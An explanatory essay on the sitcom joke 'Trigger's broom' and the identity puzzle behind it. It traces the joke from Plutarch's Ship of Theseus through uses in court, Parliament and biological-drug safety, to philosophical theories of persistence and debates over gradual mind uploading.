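# Trigger's broom: a sitcom joke about whether a thing survives the replacement of its parts

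## The scene, its forerunners and how the phrase is used

"Trigger's broom" is a British expression for a thing that still goes by its old name after repairs have replaced all its original parts. The phrase comes from *Only Fools and Horses*, a BBC television comedy in which a road sweeper called Trigger boasts that he has kept the same broom for 20 years, then mentions that it has had 17 new heads and 14 new handles. Philosophers have argued about the underlying puzzle since antiquity, usually by asking whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its keepers have replaced every plank, one by one. Later writers have asked the same question about human bodies and brains, and recently about AI systems.

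### Trigger and his medal

The programme ran from 1981 to 2003, with seven series and a run of Christmas specials. It follows Derek "Del Boy" Trotter, a market trader with a weakness for dodgy schemes, and his younger brother Rodney, who share a council flat in Peckham, south London. John Sullivan wrote all 64 episodes, according to *Shazam Production Ltd v Only Fools The Dining Experience Ltd & Ors* (2022), an Intellectual Property Enterprise Court judgment in a copyright dispute over a dinner show that used his characters. Trigger, a regular at the brothers' pub, is kind, slow and so hard to correct that he calls Rodney "Dave" throughout the programme. Roger Lloyd-Pack played him with a flat voice and a straight face.

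The broom scene is in "Heroes and Villains", which the BBC showed on Christmas Day 1996. Chortle's *'Lost' Only Fools and Horses gag comes to light* (2025) puts the audience at 21 million. In the same episode, Del and Rodney, dressed as Batman and Robin, blunder into a mugging and stop it. Del later knocks out one of the crooks with a suitcase full of dodgy goods, and the police give him an award for it.

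Trigger receives a medal from the local council for having had the same broom for 20 years, according to *Actor and star of Only Fools and Horses*, The Herald's 2014 obituary of Lloyd-Pack. Paul McMillan (2001), in *Reminds me of Trigger, the road sweeper*, a post on a forum for enthusiasts of old aircraft, described the medal as a reward for saving the council money. Trigger tells his friends that he has "maintained" the broom all that time, and adds, "It's had 17 new heads and 14 new handles in its time," as three doctors, Casadevall, Flossmann and Hunt (2017), quote the line in *Evolution of biological agents*. Sid, who runs the local café, asks how it can be the same broom in that case. In the retelling on a broom retailer's blog, The Brush and Broom's *Trigger's well-maintained broom*, Trigger answers by holding up a picture of it.

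The medal is also a joke. The council believes that it has saved the price of 20 years' worth of new brooms, but it has been buying replacement heads and handles the whole time. Replacing the parts separately does save a little, since a sound handle need not be thrown away with a worn-out head, but hardly enough to merit a medal. The saving looks large only to someone who counts brooms instead of parts and assumes that Trigger has had just one broom. The council had therefore already assumed that it was the same broom when Sid questioned it.

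Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same", and the distinction helps explain what is wrong with the photograph. *Numerical identity* is being one and the same thing. If Trigger props his broom against a wall at lunchtime and picks up that same broom afterwards, the broom he put down and the broom he picked up are numerically identical. *Qualitative identity* is being exactly alike. Two new brooms of the same make can be qualitatively identical, but they are still two brooms. A broom that loses its bristles over a winter is still numerically the same broom in spring, even though it looks very different.

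A photograph is evidence of how something looked. Trigger's picture can show that his present broom resembles the one he had in his first week in the job only if it dates from then. And if the council orders the same model of head and handle every time, the broom will match the picture whether it is the old one or a new one. Photographs sometimes help to establish numerical identity, as in a passport, because few strangers look alike, but brooms of the same make all do.

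Sid and Trigger agree about everything that happened to the broom, but they disagree about whether it is still the same broom. No witness or camera could settle that. If Trigger had filmed the broom day and night for 20 years, the film would show Sid only the replacements of head and handle that Trigger has already told him about. The Herald's obituarist thought that Sullivan's lines for Trigger "were not always quite as daft as they first appeared", and this one is a fair example, because although the photograph is a silly reply, no other object would have answered Sid's question either.

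### A ship, some knives and two axes

The joke is older than Sullivan's version. The Herald called it a variation on a paradox in Plutarch, the Greek biographer, who wrote his *Life of Theseus* around AD 100. Plutarch wrote that the Athenians kept the thirty-oared ship in which Theseus, a mythical king of Athens, had brought the young Athenians home from Crete after killing the Minotaur. They preserved it until the time of Demetrius of Phalerum, who governed Athens in the late fourth century BC, replacing decayed planks with sound timber. The ship became philosophers' standard example in a dispute about "things that grow", because a growing child also takes in new matter and loses old. Some held that it remained the same ship and others that it did not. Plutarch reported both views without choosing between them. In the seventeenth century, Hobbes made the choice harder by adding a second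 ship, built from the old planks.

People have had this argument about real ships too. The frigate USS *Constitution* dates from 1797, and as little as eight percent of the original vessel may survive. Charles Joseph Bonaparte, then Secretary of the Navy, wrote in a 1905 report that she was not the vessel Isaac Hull had used to capture the British frigate *Guerriere*. The Antique and Classic Boat Society accepts that essentially none of her original wood is left but believes that no one would call her a replica.

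In structure, though, Trigger's joke is closer to a family of stories about household tools. These tools have only two parts each, unlike a ship with its hundreds of planks, so the teller can cover both in a sentence. The French tell of Jeannot's knife, which has had several new blades and several new handles and is still Jeannot's knife. The story had reached British readers by 1844, when *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* mentioned it. The Spanish version is about a family knife, and in the Hungarian version the knife belongs to Lajos Kossuth, the leader of Hungary's 1848 revolution. In English the usual tool is grandfather's axe, which appears in *Objects of Special Devotion*, a 1982 book on popular culture edited by Ray Browne. In an American version, a museum claims to own George Washington's axe, with three replacement handles and two replacement heads; the philosopher Nicholas J. J.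 Smith cited it in a 2008 article on vague identity. Jokes of this kind spread by word of mouth, so all of them are probably older than their first appearance in print, and the order in which they arose is unknown.

The Oxford English Dictionary credits Sullivan with coining "lovely jubbly", Del's best-known catchphrase. However, the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court heard evidence that he had adapted it from an advertisement for a frozen orange drink that he remembered from his childhood in the 1950s. It is unclear whether he also adapted the broom joke from existing material.

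Trigger's version differs from the axe stories in what the owner claims. Visitors go to see Washington's axe because Washington held it. If the head and the handle have both been replaced, the museum no longer has anything he touched, which is what visitors paid to see. Trigger says that he has looked after a broom, and that includes fitting a new head when the old one wears out, so the 17 heads support his claim up to a point. Someone who laughs at both stories for the same reason has probably confused two different reasons for caring whether a thing is the original.

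### The phrase at work

In November 2001, less than five years after the broadcast, McMillan quoted the line to fellow enthusiasts and expected them to see the point. He was replying to a warning about "parts consolidation" in old aircraft, and then wondered what provenance a particular off-road vehicle could have. Provenance matters financially to restorers because a buyer will pay more for a machine with a history than for a new one built to an old pattern.

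The scene has also been used in court. District Judge Graeme Smith recalled in a letter to the *Law Gazette*, prompted by another reader's letter of December 2005, that he had relied on Trigger's medal when he was still a solicitor. The opposing claimant was trying to amend the claim step by step, and Smith argued that the result was a totally different claim from the one first pleaded. The judge accepted this and struck out the claim. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, though the barrister who appeared there did not mention Trigger.

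In the House of Commons the broom turned up in an argument about blame. Peter Bone, a Conservative MP, complained in March 2022 that the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, had used its power to bully people, and he asked whether its new chair could win a name for fairness. Christian Matheson replied for the committee that supervises the Commission. His sentence in Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2022) is rather tangled, but he seems to have hoped that Bone would not see the Commission as Trigger saw his broom. It had a new chair and largely new commissioners, and a new chief executive was on the way. If it is the same old Commission, then Bone's grievance carries over to people who had no part in causing it. Matheson wanted them to have a fresh start. (He could not have pressed the point very far. A public body does not escape its debts or its legal duties by changing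 its staff.)

Smith and Matheson both agree with Sid, as do most people who use the phrase seriously. They use it when a name has stayed the same but they suspect that the thing it referred to no longer exists.

The most careful case of this kind is a *BMJ* article on biological drugs by Casadevall and colleagues, which prints Trigger's line and Plutarch's passage together in a box. Biological drugs are large, complicated molecules such as proteins and antibodies, which manufacturers grow in living cells and then purify, stabilise and package. Unlike aspirin, a small molecule that comes out much the same from any competent factory, a biological drug is highly sensitive to how its maker produces it, and makers change their methods more often than doctors or patients tend to realise. Infliximab, an antibody prescribed for arthritis among other things, went through more than 35 alterations in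 nearly 20 years under one name. Most of these will have been minor, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator that the product is physically and chemically unchanged. But a company might alter the active substance, then the stabiliser and then the packaging, and so replace every main component of the drug. Casadevall and colleagues call this process "biological evolution" and ask whether the old drug's safety record still applies afterwards.

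They give two examples in which it apparently did not. Recombinant erythropoietin treats anaemia. In rare cases the patient's body makes antibodies against it and red blood cell production collapses, a condition called pure red cell aplasia. Doctors reported three such patients worldwide in the drug's first decade on the market. Cases then rose in Europe, where the manufacturer had introduced a version with changes, notably to the stabiliser and packaging. Nobody established the exact cause, but the numbers fell again after a concerted effort to change how people made, stored and injected the drug.

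The other example is interferon beta, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. Its maker introduced a new cell clone in 2003 and a new stabiliser in 2007. European regulators approved the resulting product and American regulators did not, creating a natural experiment. In short trials the new version did better than the old one because it provoked fewer antibodies. Doctors in the countries that had adopted it then began to report kidney failure from thrombotic microangiopathy, a disease of the small blood vessels. The original had produced three known cases worldwide in almost a decade. Where researchers looked for cases among patients on the new version, they found about one for every 1,000 patient-years of treatment, and between 10 and 20 percent of the affected patients died. The improvement may have caused the harm, because fewer antibodies leave more of the drug active, and interferon beta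 is toxic to small vessels in large enough amounts.

The trials gave no warning because they were too small. Trials of an altered product typically cover a few hundred patient-years. At a rate of one case per 1,000 patient-years, the expected number of cases in a trial of 300 patient-years is 0.3, and about three in four such trials would have none. Trials of an original drug cover many thousands of patient-years, and at 5,000 the expected number is five. After approval, regulators depend mostly on voluntary reports from doctors, and few doctors send them. Those reports are then pooled with the long, clean record of the older formulation, which dilutes them further. The better the reputation the older formulation has earned, the harder it is to notice that the altered product is different.

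This evidence is limited because it rests largely on voluntary reports, and some regulators and manufacturers have questioned it for that reason. Casadevall and colleagues also had a stake, since they had helped identify both problems. They respond to the objection about voluntary reports by saying that the lack of rigorous studies is the problem they are complaining about. That is reasonable, but the studies are still lacking.

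Strictly speaking, the doctors' question differs from Sid's. Sid wants to know whether Trigger has had one broom. A patient wants this year's interferon to be like the 1998 product in every respect that could hurt her, which is a question of qualitative identity. She has no reason to care whether the two are numerically the same product. A photograph like Trigger's can't settle Sid's question, but it would be the right kind of evidence for hers if it were sharp enough. The manufacturer's laboratory comparison and short trial are evidence of the same kind. They show a likeness only in the features that somebody thought to measure, and people may assume the other features match because the brand name is the same.

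Casadevall and colleagues therefore recommend that doctors stop treating decades of use as a guarantee of safety, and keep reporting serious side effects however familiar the drug. They want specialists to talk to one another and to the safety agencies, because kidney, heart and blood doctors had reported the interferon disease under three different names. They favour registries that actively follow patients and track manufacturing changes, as British rheumatologists had done for over a decade. British neurologists were already monitoring their interferon patients, but they collected data only on efficacy, not safety, because their aim was to find out whether the drug was worth its price. Casadevall and colleagues also call for research into which alterations cause harm. They wrote that nobody yet knew whether a drug's safety changes because of one critical replacement or through the accumulation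 of many.

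## Is it the same broom? The arithmetic and the answers

A broom's replacements, unlike a drug's, are easy to count. Including the originals, Trigger has had 18 heads and 15 handles. The 31 replacements over 20 years average one every 7.7 months. He gives no dates, but if every head lasted equally long, and every handle likewise, each head lasted a little over 13 months and each handle 16. No part of the broom the council first gave him would then have been left after 16 months, and he would have looked after its replacements for another 18 years and eight months.

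How many different combinations he swept with depends on a detail he leaves out. If he never changed the head and the handle on the same occasion, there were 32 successive pairings, and each shared a part with the one before. But a sweeper who has gone to the stores for a new handle might well pick up a new head too. If all 14 handle changes coincided with head changes, there were only 18 pairings, and 14 times nothing carried over from one to the next. That looks less like maintenance than like getting a new broom in two pieces. (Perfectly regular wear would give 30 pairings, because a head and a handle would fall due together after 80 months and again after 160.)

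The difference between these histories can be very slight. Suppose both parts wear out on the same day. Trigger can throw them away and screw a new head to a new handle, or he can fit the new head to the old handle and then replace the handle. He ends up with the same two new parts either way. But if he does it the second way, every pairing shares a part with the one before, because the new head was on the old handle for about a minute.

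Even if Trigger always changed one part at a time, so that each broom shared a part with the next, the last broom need not share any part with the first. If he starts with head 1 on handle 1, a new head gives him head 2 on handle 1, and a new handle then gives him head 2 on handle 2, which has no part in common with the original. Similarly, Ann can share a mother with her half-brother Bob, and Bob can share a father with his half-sister Carol, though Ann and Carol have no parent in common.

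Numerical identity is transitive, meaning that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) derives this from Leibniz's Law, the principle that if *a* and *b* are one thing, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. If *b* is identical with *c* but *a* is not, then something is true of *b* that is false of *a*, so *a* and *b* are not one thing.

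Trigger therefore has to show that his broom survived each change, and a shared part alone doesn't show that. If it did, he has had the same broom for all 20 years, however little of the original is left. Sid has to say that at one of the changes the old broom stopped existing and a new one took its place.

It is awkward to say that a ship ended when a particular plank was replaced. Hardly anyone will think the ship has gone after losing one plank in a thousand, and the same is true of the next plank. Sid can more easily say when the broom ended. On the regular schedule, the last original part goes at the second change, so he has two obvious points to choose from. Each involves the loss of a whole head or a whole handle, which is a much larger part of a broom than one plank is of a ship.

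In *On Mereological Essentialism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga gives the example of a car that is still the same car after it gets a new tyre, whereas a tyre fitted to a new car becomes part of a different whole. A ship's plank is clearly like the tyre, but it is hard to say which part of a broom is. Someone who thinks the head is the real broom, because it does the sweeping, could say that Trigger has had 18 brooms, while someone who thinks the handle is the real broom would say 15.

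A ship also differs from a broom in that it is still a ship when a plank is missing, while a broom without its head is just a stick. Trigger therefore has to accept that his broom can be in pieces for a few minutes and still be the same broom afterwards.

### The brooms in the bin

That concession creates a problem for him with Hobbes's second ship, built from the old planks. Hobbes thought that this ship would also be the original, so two ships would be numerically the same, "which is absurd".

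Trigger has thrown away 17 heads and 14 handles, enough to make 14 other brooms with three heads left over. One of them could be the original head on the original handle. Apart from the wear, that broom would be exactly what the council gave him 20 years ago. It could exist alongside the broom he uses now, so they would be two brooms, and they couldn't both be the one he started with.

The rival broom has a respectable claim to be the original, since a bed taken apart to move house is still the same bed when it is put back together. But if the original is whichever broom has the best claim, there is an odd consequence: Trigger's broom could be the original on Tuesday and stop being so on Wednesday because a colleague had screwed two discarded parts together.

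Hobbes's shipwrights replaced each plank once, so the old planks could make only one rival ship. Trigger's discarded heads and handles could make 14 rival brooms. If he replaced the head and the handle alternately until he had used all the new handles, all 14 could be pairings he actually swept with. Head 7 on handle 7 would then have as good a claim to be the broom of some past year as head 1 on handle 1 has to be the broom of the first year.

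### What a philosopher could tell Sid

Sid's best ally is Roderick Chisholm, an American philosopher who defended *mereological essentialism*, the view that a thing cannot gain or lose any part and still exist. In a 1973 address, which Plantinga's paper answers, Chisholm described a table improvised from a stump and a board. The same stump with a different board would have made a very similar table, but not the same one. He then imagined someone making a table on Monday by joining A to B, replacing A with C on Tuesday, and replacing B with D on Wednesday. By Wednesday none of Monday's table is left, just as none of Trigger's original broom is left after one new head and one new handle.

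If Chisholm is right, Trigger's replacement heads and handles have given him at least 18 brooms and perhaps 32. He would have had far more, because bristles are parts too and he must lose several in a morning. This is the main problem with the view. Plantinga points out that it implies a man's body goes out of existence whenever he has a haircut. Plantinga also distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of the principle. Perhaps a table made from a particular stump and board had to have them as parts at some time, but it doesn't follow that it has to keep them. Sid needs the stronger claim, that a thing must keep its parts.

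Chisholm tried to soften the result by distinguishing a strict sense of "the same" from a loose and popular one. Strictly, a succession of tables each stood in for "the table" for a day, while loosely, one table lasted from Monday to Wednesday. Sid would then be strictly right and Trigger loosely right. Plantinga objected that this puts two tables in the same spot on Monday, one that lasts and one that doesn't, and thought that a committed essentialist should deny that the lasting one exists. In the 1970s, when Plantinga was writing, the President of the United States had formerly been Richard Nixon and was now Gerald Ford, but no man had been first Nixon and then Ford. On this suggestion, "Trigger's broom" is more like a job title that several brooms have held in turn.

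Trigger's friends would more likely defend him by saying that it has gone on being the same sort of broom and doing the same work. The philosopher Brian Smart thought that continuity of form and function made the ship an easy case. *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, by Rose, Machery and colleagues, quotes his opinion that the repaired ship is the "obvious solution" and that the usual rules of identity cope perfectly well. But form and function aren't enough. If Trigger lost his broom on Sunday and the council gave him another of the same make on Monday, the new one would have the same form and do the same job, but nobody would call it the same broom. So his friends have to add that some part must carry over at each change. Whether it is the same broom can then depend on whether he fitted the new head to the old handle for a minute before replacing the handle too.

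Another way to side with Trigger is to say that he has always been holding two things, a broom and the pair of parts that make it up. Squashing a clay statue destroys the statue but not the clay, so some philosophers conclude that the clay makes up the statue without being identical to it. In the same way, head 1 and handle 1 made up the broom at the start, and head 18 and handle 15 make it up now. The rival broom, reassembled from the old parts, is the old pair of parts but not the old broom. This answers Hobbes rather neatly, but it means that whenever Trigger picks up his broom, he also picks up a second object with the same shape and weight, in the same place. If he puts the broom through a window, the broom and the pair of parts each break the glass, though one cause seems to be enough.

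These two objects consist of the same atoms in the same arrangement, so it is also hard to see why one can survive a new head when the other can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Catherine Sutton proposes that the difference lies in how each is related to human intentions. That is plausible for a broom, because it is Trigger who treats a new head as a repair. But then whether he still has the same broom depends partly on whether he thinks of the new head as a repair.

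David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that objects extend through time much as roads extend through space. On his account, the stages of a broom's history are *temporal parts*, which belong to the broom just as its handle does. Lewis wanted to explain how one thing can have incompatible properties. A road can be wide in one village and narrow in another because it has a wide part and a narrow part. Similarly, a broom can have straight bristles one year and splayed bristles the next because it has a different stage in each year.

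The theory of temporal parts can also account for the rival broom. Just as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, two long-lasting brooms can share their first 13 months, after which one continues through Trigger's repairs and the other through the parts he threw away. But if a colleague rebuilds the original this afternoon, it follows that Trigger was already holding two brooms 20 years ago, though nobody could have known. Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley avoid this by holding that "the broom" refers only to its present stage, which counts as having had 17 new heads because of how it is related to earlier stages. But no stage is identical to any earlier one, even without repairs. A broom that has never had a new part therefore lasts in the same way as Trigger's, by having one stage after another, and Sid presumably thinks the two brooms differ more than that.

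Lewis also wrote that identity is "utterly simple and unproblematic". Everything is identical to itself and to nothing else, so an apparent problem about identity must be about something else. In Trigger's case it may just be about the word "same". If "the same broom" means the same parts, Sid is right. If it means one broom kept in continuous repair, Trigger is right, as his council implied by giving him a medal. The British philosopher Peter Geach argued that "the same" is incomplete unless we say the same *what*, so Trigger could have the same broom but a different collection of parts. Critics reply that this conflicts with Leibniz's Law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*, Chisholm thought that the facts left the ship's identity somewhat open, and that people would leave a real case to the courts.

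This answer is weak because Sid doesn't seem to be proposing a definition. He thinks Trigger is wrong, and still thinks so when he has all the facts. Anyone who calls the dispute verbal needs to explain why it feels to him like more than that. For a broom, though, it is probably the best answer available, because who is right makes no difference to the sweeping. And if the argument is about a word, how people use that word is a question of fact.

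### Asking people

Rose and colleagues put a version of the puzzle to 2,722 people in 22 countries. In it, John builds a rowboat called Drifter and replaces every plank over thirty years. He keeps the old planks and later assembles them into a second boat from the original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends. Suzy says Drifter is the repaired boat, because new planks are just normal maintenance, while Andy says it is the boat with the original planks. The researchers left out 296 people who had misunderstood which boat was which, and 64 percent of the remaining 2,426 agreed with Suzy.

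The figure varied widely by place. In Italy 82 percent chose the repaired boat, and in Mongolia 50 percent. Among 56 Nasa people, an indigenous group in Colombia, 71 percent chose the original planks. So did 63 percent of a Bedouin sample in Israel, but with only 38 people that could be chance. The British sample was also too evenly split to rule out chance. People on both sides were confident, with an average certainty of about 79 out of 100. More reflective people were more evenly divided. Of those with full marks on a short test of reflective thinking, 58 percent chose the repaired boat, compared with 76 percent of those who scored zero.

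Rose and colleagues concluded that people everywhere use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, but weigh them differently, and that the ship is therefore a genuine puzzle. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), Campdelacreu and colleagues replied that the results were no evidence of a puzzle. They argued that a puzzle should draw the same person to both answers, whereas a survey in which some people confidently give one answer and others just as confidently give the opposite shows only that they disagree.

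Vilius Dranseika, in *Two Ships of Theseus*, tested this by letting people answer "both" or "neither". In five studies, each with about a hundred British and American participants or a few more, "both" was always the most common answer, chosen by 44 to 71 percent. "Neither" never got above 7 percent. So the objection was fair, but many people do feel drawn to both answers when they are allowed to say so.

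Dranseika also made participants choose one boat. When John's friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66 percent picked the repaired boat. When they wanted it for a museum exhibition of local rowers' first boats, only 50 percent did. The samples are small, but the difference is what one would expect if people want a boat that floats for an outing and the original wood for an exhibition. Trigger's broom and George Washington's axe differ in much the same way.

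These experiments don't show what share of people would side with Trigger. Participants chose between two boats, and someone can think the repaired boat has the better claim without thinking it would have a good one by itself. A boat also has many planks, so the experiments can't show whether people are less willing to call something the same object when half of it is replaced at once.

The Drifter story came from earlier experiments by David Rose, who suspected that people care most about whether a thing still does its job. He told some participants that the repaired boat still worked perfectly, told others the same about the boat with the original planks, and told a third group nothing about how well either worked. He analysed answers from 320 online participants recruited in America, some of whom read similar stories about an organism or a rock. They answered on a scale from 1, for the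 repaired object, to 7, for the one with the original parts. For the boat, the average was 2.79 when the repaired one worked, 5.03 when the one with the original planks worked, and 3.75 when the story didn't mention function.

People might have assumed that John wouldn't lend his friends a broken boat, so Rose ran the experiment again with friends who only wanted to paint Drifter's portrait, and the averages hardly changed. He even found the effect with the rock, whose purpose was to soothe John's eczema. Rose thought that if ordinary judgements about persistence depend on purpose even for rocks, philosophers should stop treating them as a guide. Tobia, Rose and Schaffer later compared the effects of purpose and value in four more studies, reported in *Folk teleology drives persistence judgments*, and found that purpose, rather than value, directly affected people's answers.

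If that is right, few people would consider the original head on the original handle to be Trigger's broom, because he presumably threw the head away when it stopped sweeping.

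## From brooms to brains: gradual replacement and mind uploading

In August 2014 the BBC broadcast another scene about a broom whose head and handle are repeatedly replaced, this time in its science fiction series *Doctor Who*. The Doctor, an alien time traveller, occasionally changes into a new body, which lets the BBC recast the part. At the start of the episode "Deep Breath" he has just changed bodies and is not sure who he is. His opponent, the Half-Faced Man, is a robot from a crashed spaceship. According to Tardis Wiki's *Deep Breath (TV story)*, it has spent millions of years rebuilding itself, partly with organs cut from living people.

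The Doctor asks the robot to imagine a broom that gets a new handle, then a new brush, over and over. "Is it still the same broom?" he says, according to Key's *Doctor Who*, a recap for a comics website. He evidently thinks not, because he then tells the robot, "There's not a trace of the original you left." He hands it a silver platter to look at its stolen face, and sees his own reflected in the back.

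British reviewers recognised the broom as Trigger's. CultBox's *‘Doctor Who’ Series 8 Episode 1* called the problem "the Trigger's Broom Conundrum" and applied it to the Doctor, who had a different head and a different body, but was of course still the Doctor, it concluded. The blogger Tessier, who also thought of *Only Fools and Horses*, could accept that the Doctor was the same man but was less sure that the programme, then in its thirty-fourth season, was the same programme.

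Someone who judged by parts would reach the opposite verdicts. The robot replaced itself bit by bit, as the Athenians did their ship, and the Doctor says that the original has gone. The Doctor got a whole new body at once, which is more like screwing a new head to a new handle, yet the reviewers readily called him the same man. His friend Clara took longer to accept him, and a telephone call from his previous self helped persuade her. With people, memory and character seem to matter more than parts.

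### One neuron at a time

Philosophers of mind discuss a version of the robot's story in the debate about *mind uploading*, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, David Chalmers (2014) describes how this might happen gradually. A tiny machine attaches itself to one neuron, a signalling cell in the brain, and learns how that neuron responds to its neighbours. Once the machine can imitate the neuron well enough, it takes the neuron's place. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals they would have received from the neuron, so they respond in the same way, and the person's speech and movements don't change. The machine then repeats the procedure on the other neurons, one at a time. When none are left, the person still talks and acts exactly as before.

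Nobody can do this, and it may be impossible, since it would require a computer to work out everything a neuron does that affects its neighbours. The replacement would also have to be faster than "gradual" suggests. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, point out that replacing all of the brain's neurons, about 86 billion, in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 every second, day and night. Even if the surgeons took eight years, they would have to replace more than 300 a second.

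People conclude from the story both that the result would be conscious and that it would be the same person. Chalmers separates these claims by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would be conscious in the same way he is, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The two men are qualitatively but not numerically identical. An artificial brain could therefore be fully conscious but belong to a different person.

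### Would the result be conscious?

Chalmers sees three things that could happen to a person's consciousness during the replacement. It could disappear suddenly, fade gradually, or last throughout.

Suppose consciousness vanishes when the surgeons replace one particular component. They could have replaced that component in ten smaller pieces instead, and consciousness would then either fade over the ten steps or vanish at one of them. If it vanished at one, they could divide that piece as well. Eventually, either consciousness fades or someone loses an entire mental life when the surgeons replace a single neuron or a fragment of one. Chalmers finds the second outcome extremely unlikely.

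If consciousness instead faded gradually, the person might, halfway through, see only in black and white, or see but no longer hear. Yet the artificial neurons would send all the right signals, so she would still sort red socks from green ones and, if asked, insist that nothing had changed. She would be conscious but hugely mistaken about what she was conscious of. Chalmers finds this hard to believe too, and concludes that consciousness most probably lasts throughout.

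He also predicts that most people would accept this view once they had friends with partly artificial brains. They probably would, but that is no evidence for it, because the friends would be just as convincing if their experience had faded. The procedure guarantees the same behaviour in all three cases, so asking the person how she feels would not show which one had occurred.

Some theorists accept that consciousness would fade. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), roughly the information that a system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. Feedback between the parts raises it. A brain is full of feedback connections, whereas each transistor in an ordinary computer depends on only a few others, so the computer's Φ stays low whatever program it runs. As Shanahan (2015),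 in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, explains, it follows that a person's consciousness would dwindle as a computer took over the work of more and more neurons. (The theory objects to the computer's wiring rather than to silicon. Artificial neurons with the same physical connections as the old ones might escape the objection.)

Shanahan tries to make this denial uncomfortable by imagining that surgeons replace Tononi's own neurons without telling him. This "Twin Tononi" goes on defending the theory and insisting that he is conscious. When someone shows him a scan of his head, he has to give up either the theory or his claim to be conscious, and Shanahan is sure that he would give up the theory. Shanahan then imagines offering the real Tononi $10,000 to become the twin for a while. The twin will be tortured, and then the surgeons will wipe the memory and switch the old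 neurons back on. If the theory is right, nobody will feel the torture, but Shanahan doubts that even the poorest believer in the theory would accept the offer.

I would be surprised if he were wrong about that, but refusing the money shows very little.

Someone 95 percent sure of the theory could still sensibly decline, because there would be a one-in-twenty risk of real torture. Shanahan has a better argument, which is about self-knowledge. Tononi says he is certain that he is conscious, but he has not measured his Φ. The twin makes the same claim through a matching chain of causes, with a low Φ. It is hard to see why, under the theory, one of them would know he is conscious and the other would be mistaken. Tononi could reply that he knows it simply by having the experience, but then his saying so gives no one else a reason to believe him.

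Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) raise a more recent objection in *Position*, a conference paper which argues that people may unplug a machine that begs for its life. They hold that experience is a basic feature of reality, and that a conscious subject has to take the physical form of a living thing, one that makes its own parts out of raw matter. Artificial neurons don't do that, and neither does the Half-Faced Man, who has kept himself going for millions of years with other people's body parts. They therefore predict the fading that Chalmers finds incredible. The patient's thoughts would come to feel mechanical or foreign, and finally experience would end, while the patient's behaviour stayed perfect.

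As partial support, Bekkers and Ciaunica cite people with artificial limbs, one of whom compared the experience to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial leg does not send the nerves the signals a real leg sends, which may be why its owner notices and mentions the difference. The patient in the thought experiment never mentions one. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a patient who reported no change after complete replacement would be evidence against them. However, a patient who behaves as before would report no change, so they should expect that report even if they are right.

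### Would it be the same person?

To examine identity, Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who has 1 percent of his brain replaced with silicon circuits every month. After 100 months he has no neurons left. It seems natural to say that each month Dave is the same person he was the month before. Since identity is transitive, the man with the silicon brain is still Dave.

This is Trigger's argument with more steps, which make it harder to reject. Sid can point to the loss of a whole head or handle, but someone who says that Dave died in month 50 has to explain why that 1 percent mattered more than the others. If Chalmers divides the month's work into smaller and smaller pieces, his opponent has to say that losing one neuron killed Dave. Neurons die throughout ordinary life, so we might all have already died that way without noticing.

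The opponent could say that Dave dies by degrees, surviving almost entirely from one month to the next but hardly at all over all 100 months. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us. That is a good answer to someone who cares about keeping the same matter, but a weaker one to someone who cares about living tissue, because the body replaces living tissue with more living tissue. Trigger likewise replaced each broom head with another broom head, whereas Dave's treatment replaces living tissue with something that isn't living tissue.

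Chalmers's strongest argument that Dave survives assumes that Dave is awake the whole time. Replacing one neuron would not interrupt his stream of consciousness. If no single replacement interrupts it, the same stream continues from beginning to end, and Chalmers thinks a single stream belongs to a single person. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading and says he would happily undergo it.

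In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, Eric Olson argues that nobody could move into a computer by having their brain scanned. He imagines two Wittgenstein societies that have the same scan of the philosopher's brain. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein back to attract visitors. The British society wants only a replica to answer its many questions, because it thinks Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan, yet reviving a man must differ in some way from copying him. A society could also load the scan into two computers, and Wittgenstein could not be both of the results.

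Olson concedes that gradual uploading largely avoids these problems, but he argues that we are material things, most likely animals. Nobody can send an animal by telegraph, and scanning an animal's brain leaves the animal where it is. Olson allows that a material thing can change all its parts, but not all at once. By that rule, the broom can survive as long as Trigger never replaced the head and the handle together, and the rule does not seem to exclude Dave's survival either.

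Much depends on where Dave's new parts are. A new head becomes part of Trigger's broom because he screws it on. If Dave's circuits are in a computer across the room and communicate with his body by radio, it is much less clear that they become part of an animal. The animal seems to lose its brain gradually while something else takes over its thinking. Olson remarks that you couldn't point to a computer and say that it was once an embryo. Circuits inside Dave's skull are a harder case for Olson, because a man with an artificial hip is still an animal and presumably the same one.

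### Slow, fast and all at once

Wiley and Koene wrote their paper against people who think that gradual uploading is possible and all-at-once uploading is not, though Olson doubts that anyone thinks this. These people believe that slow replacement preserves a person, while *scan-and-copy* kills the person and makes somebody else. In scan-and-copy, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, scan it and build a new one from the data. Wiley and Koene assume that both procedures work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom.

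Wiley and Koene connect gradual replacement to scan-and-copy through an imaginary procedure in between. An artificial neuron is placed beside every real one, and a single switch transfers all the work at the same moment. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. The new neurons are some tens of microns (thousandths of a millimetre) from the old ones, whereas a copy made from a scan might be across the room. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a person should survive a move of microns and not one of metres. They add that the tiny moves come to hundreds or thousands of kilometres in total, but this is a weak argument, since each neuron's work still moves only microns. Even so, it is hard to see how distance itself could matter.

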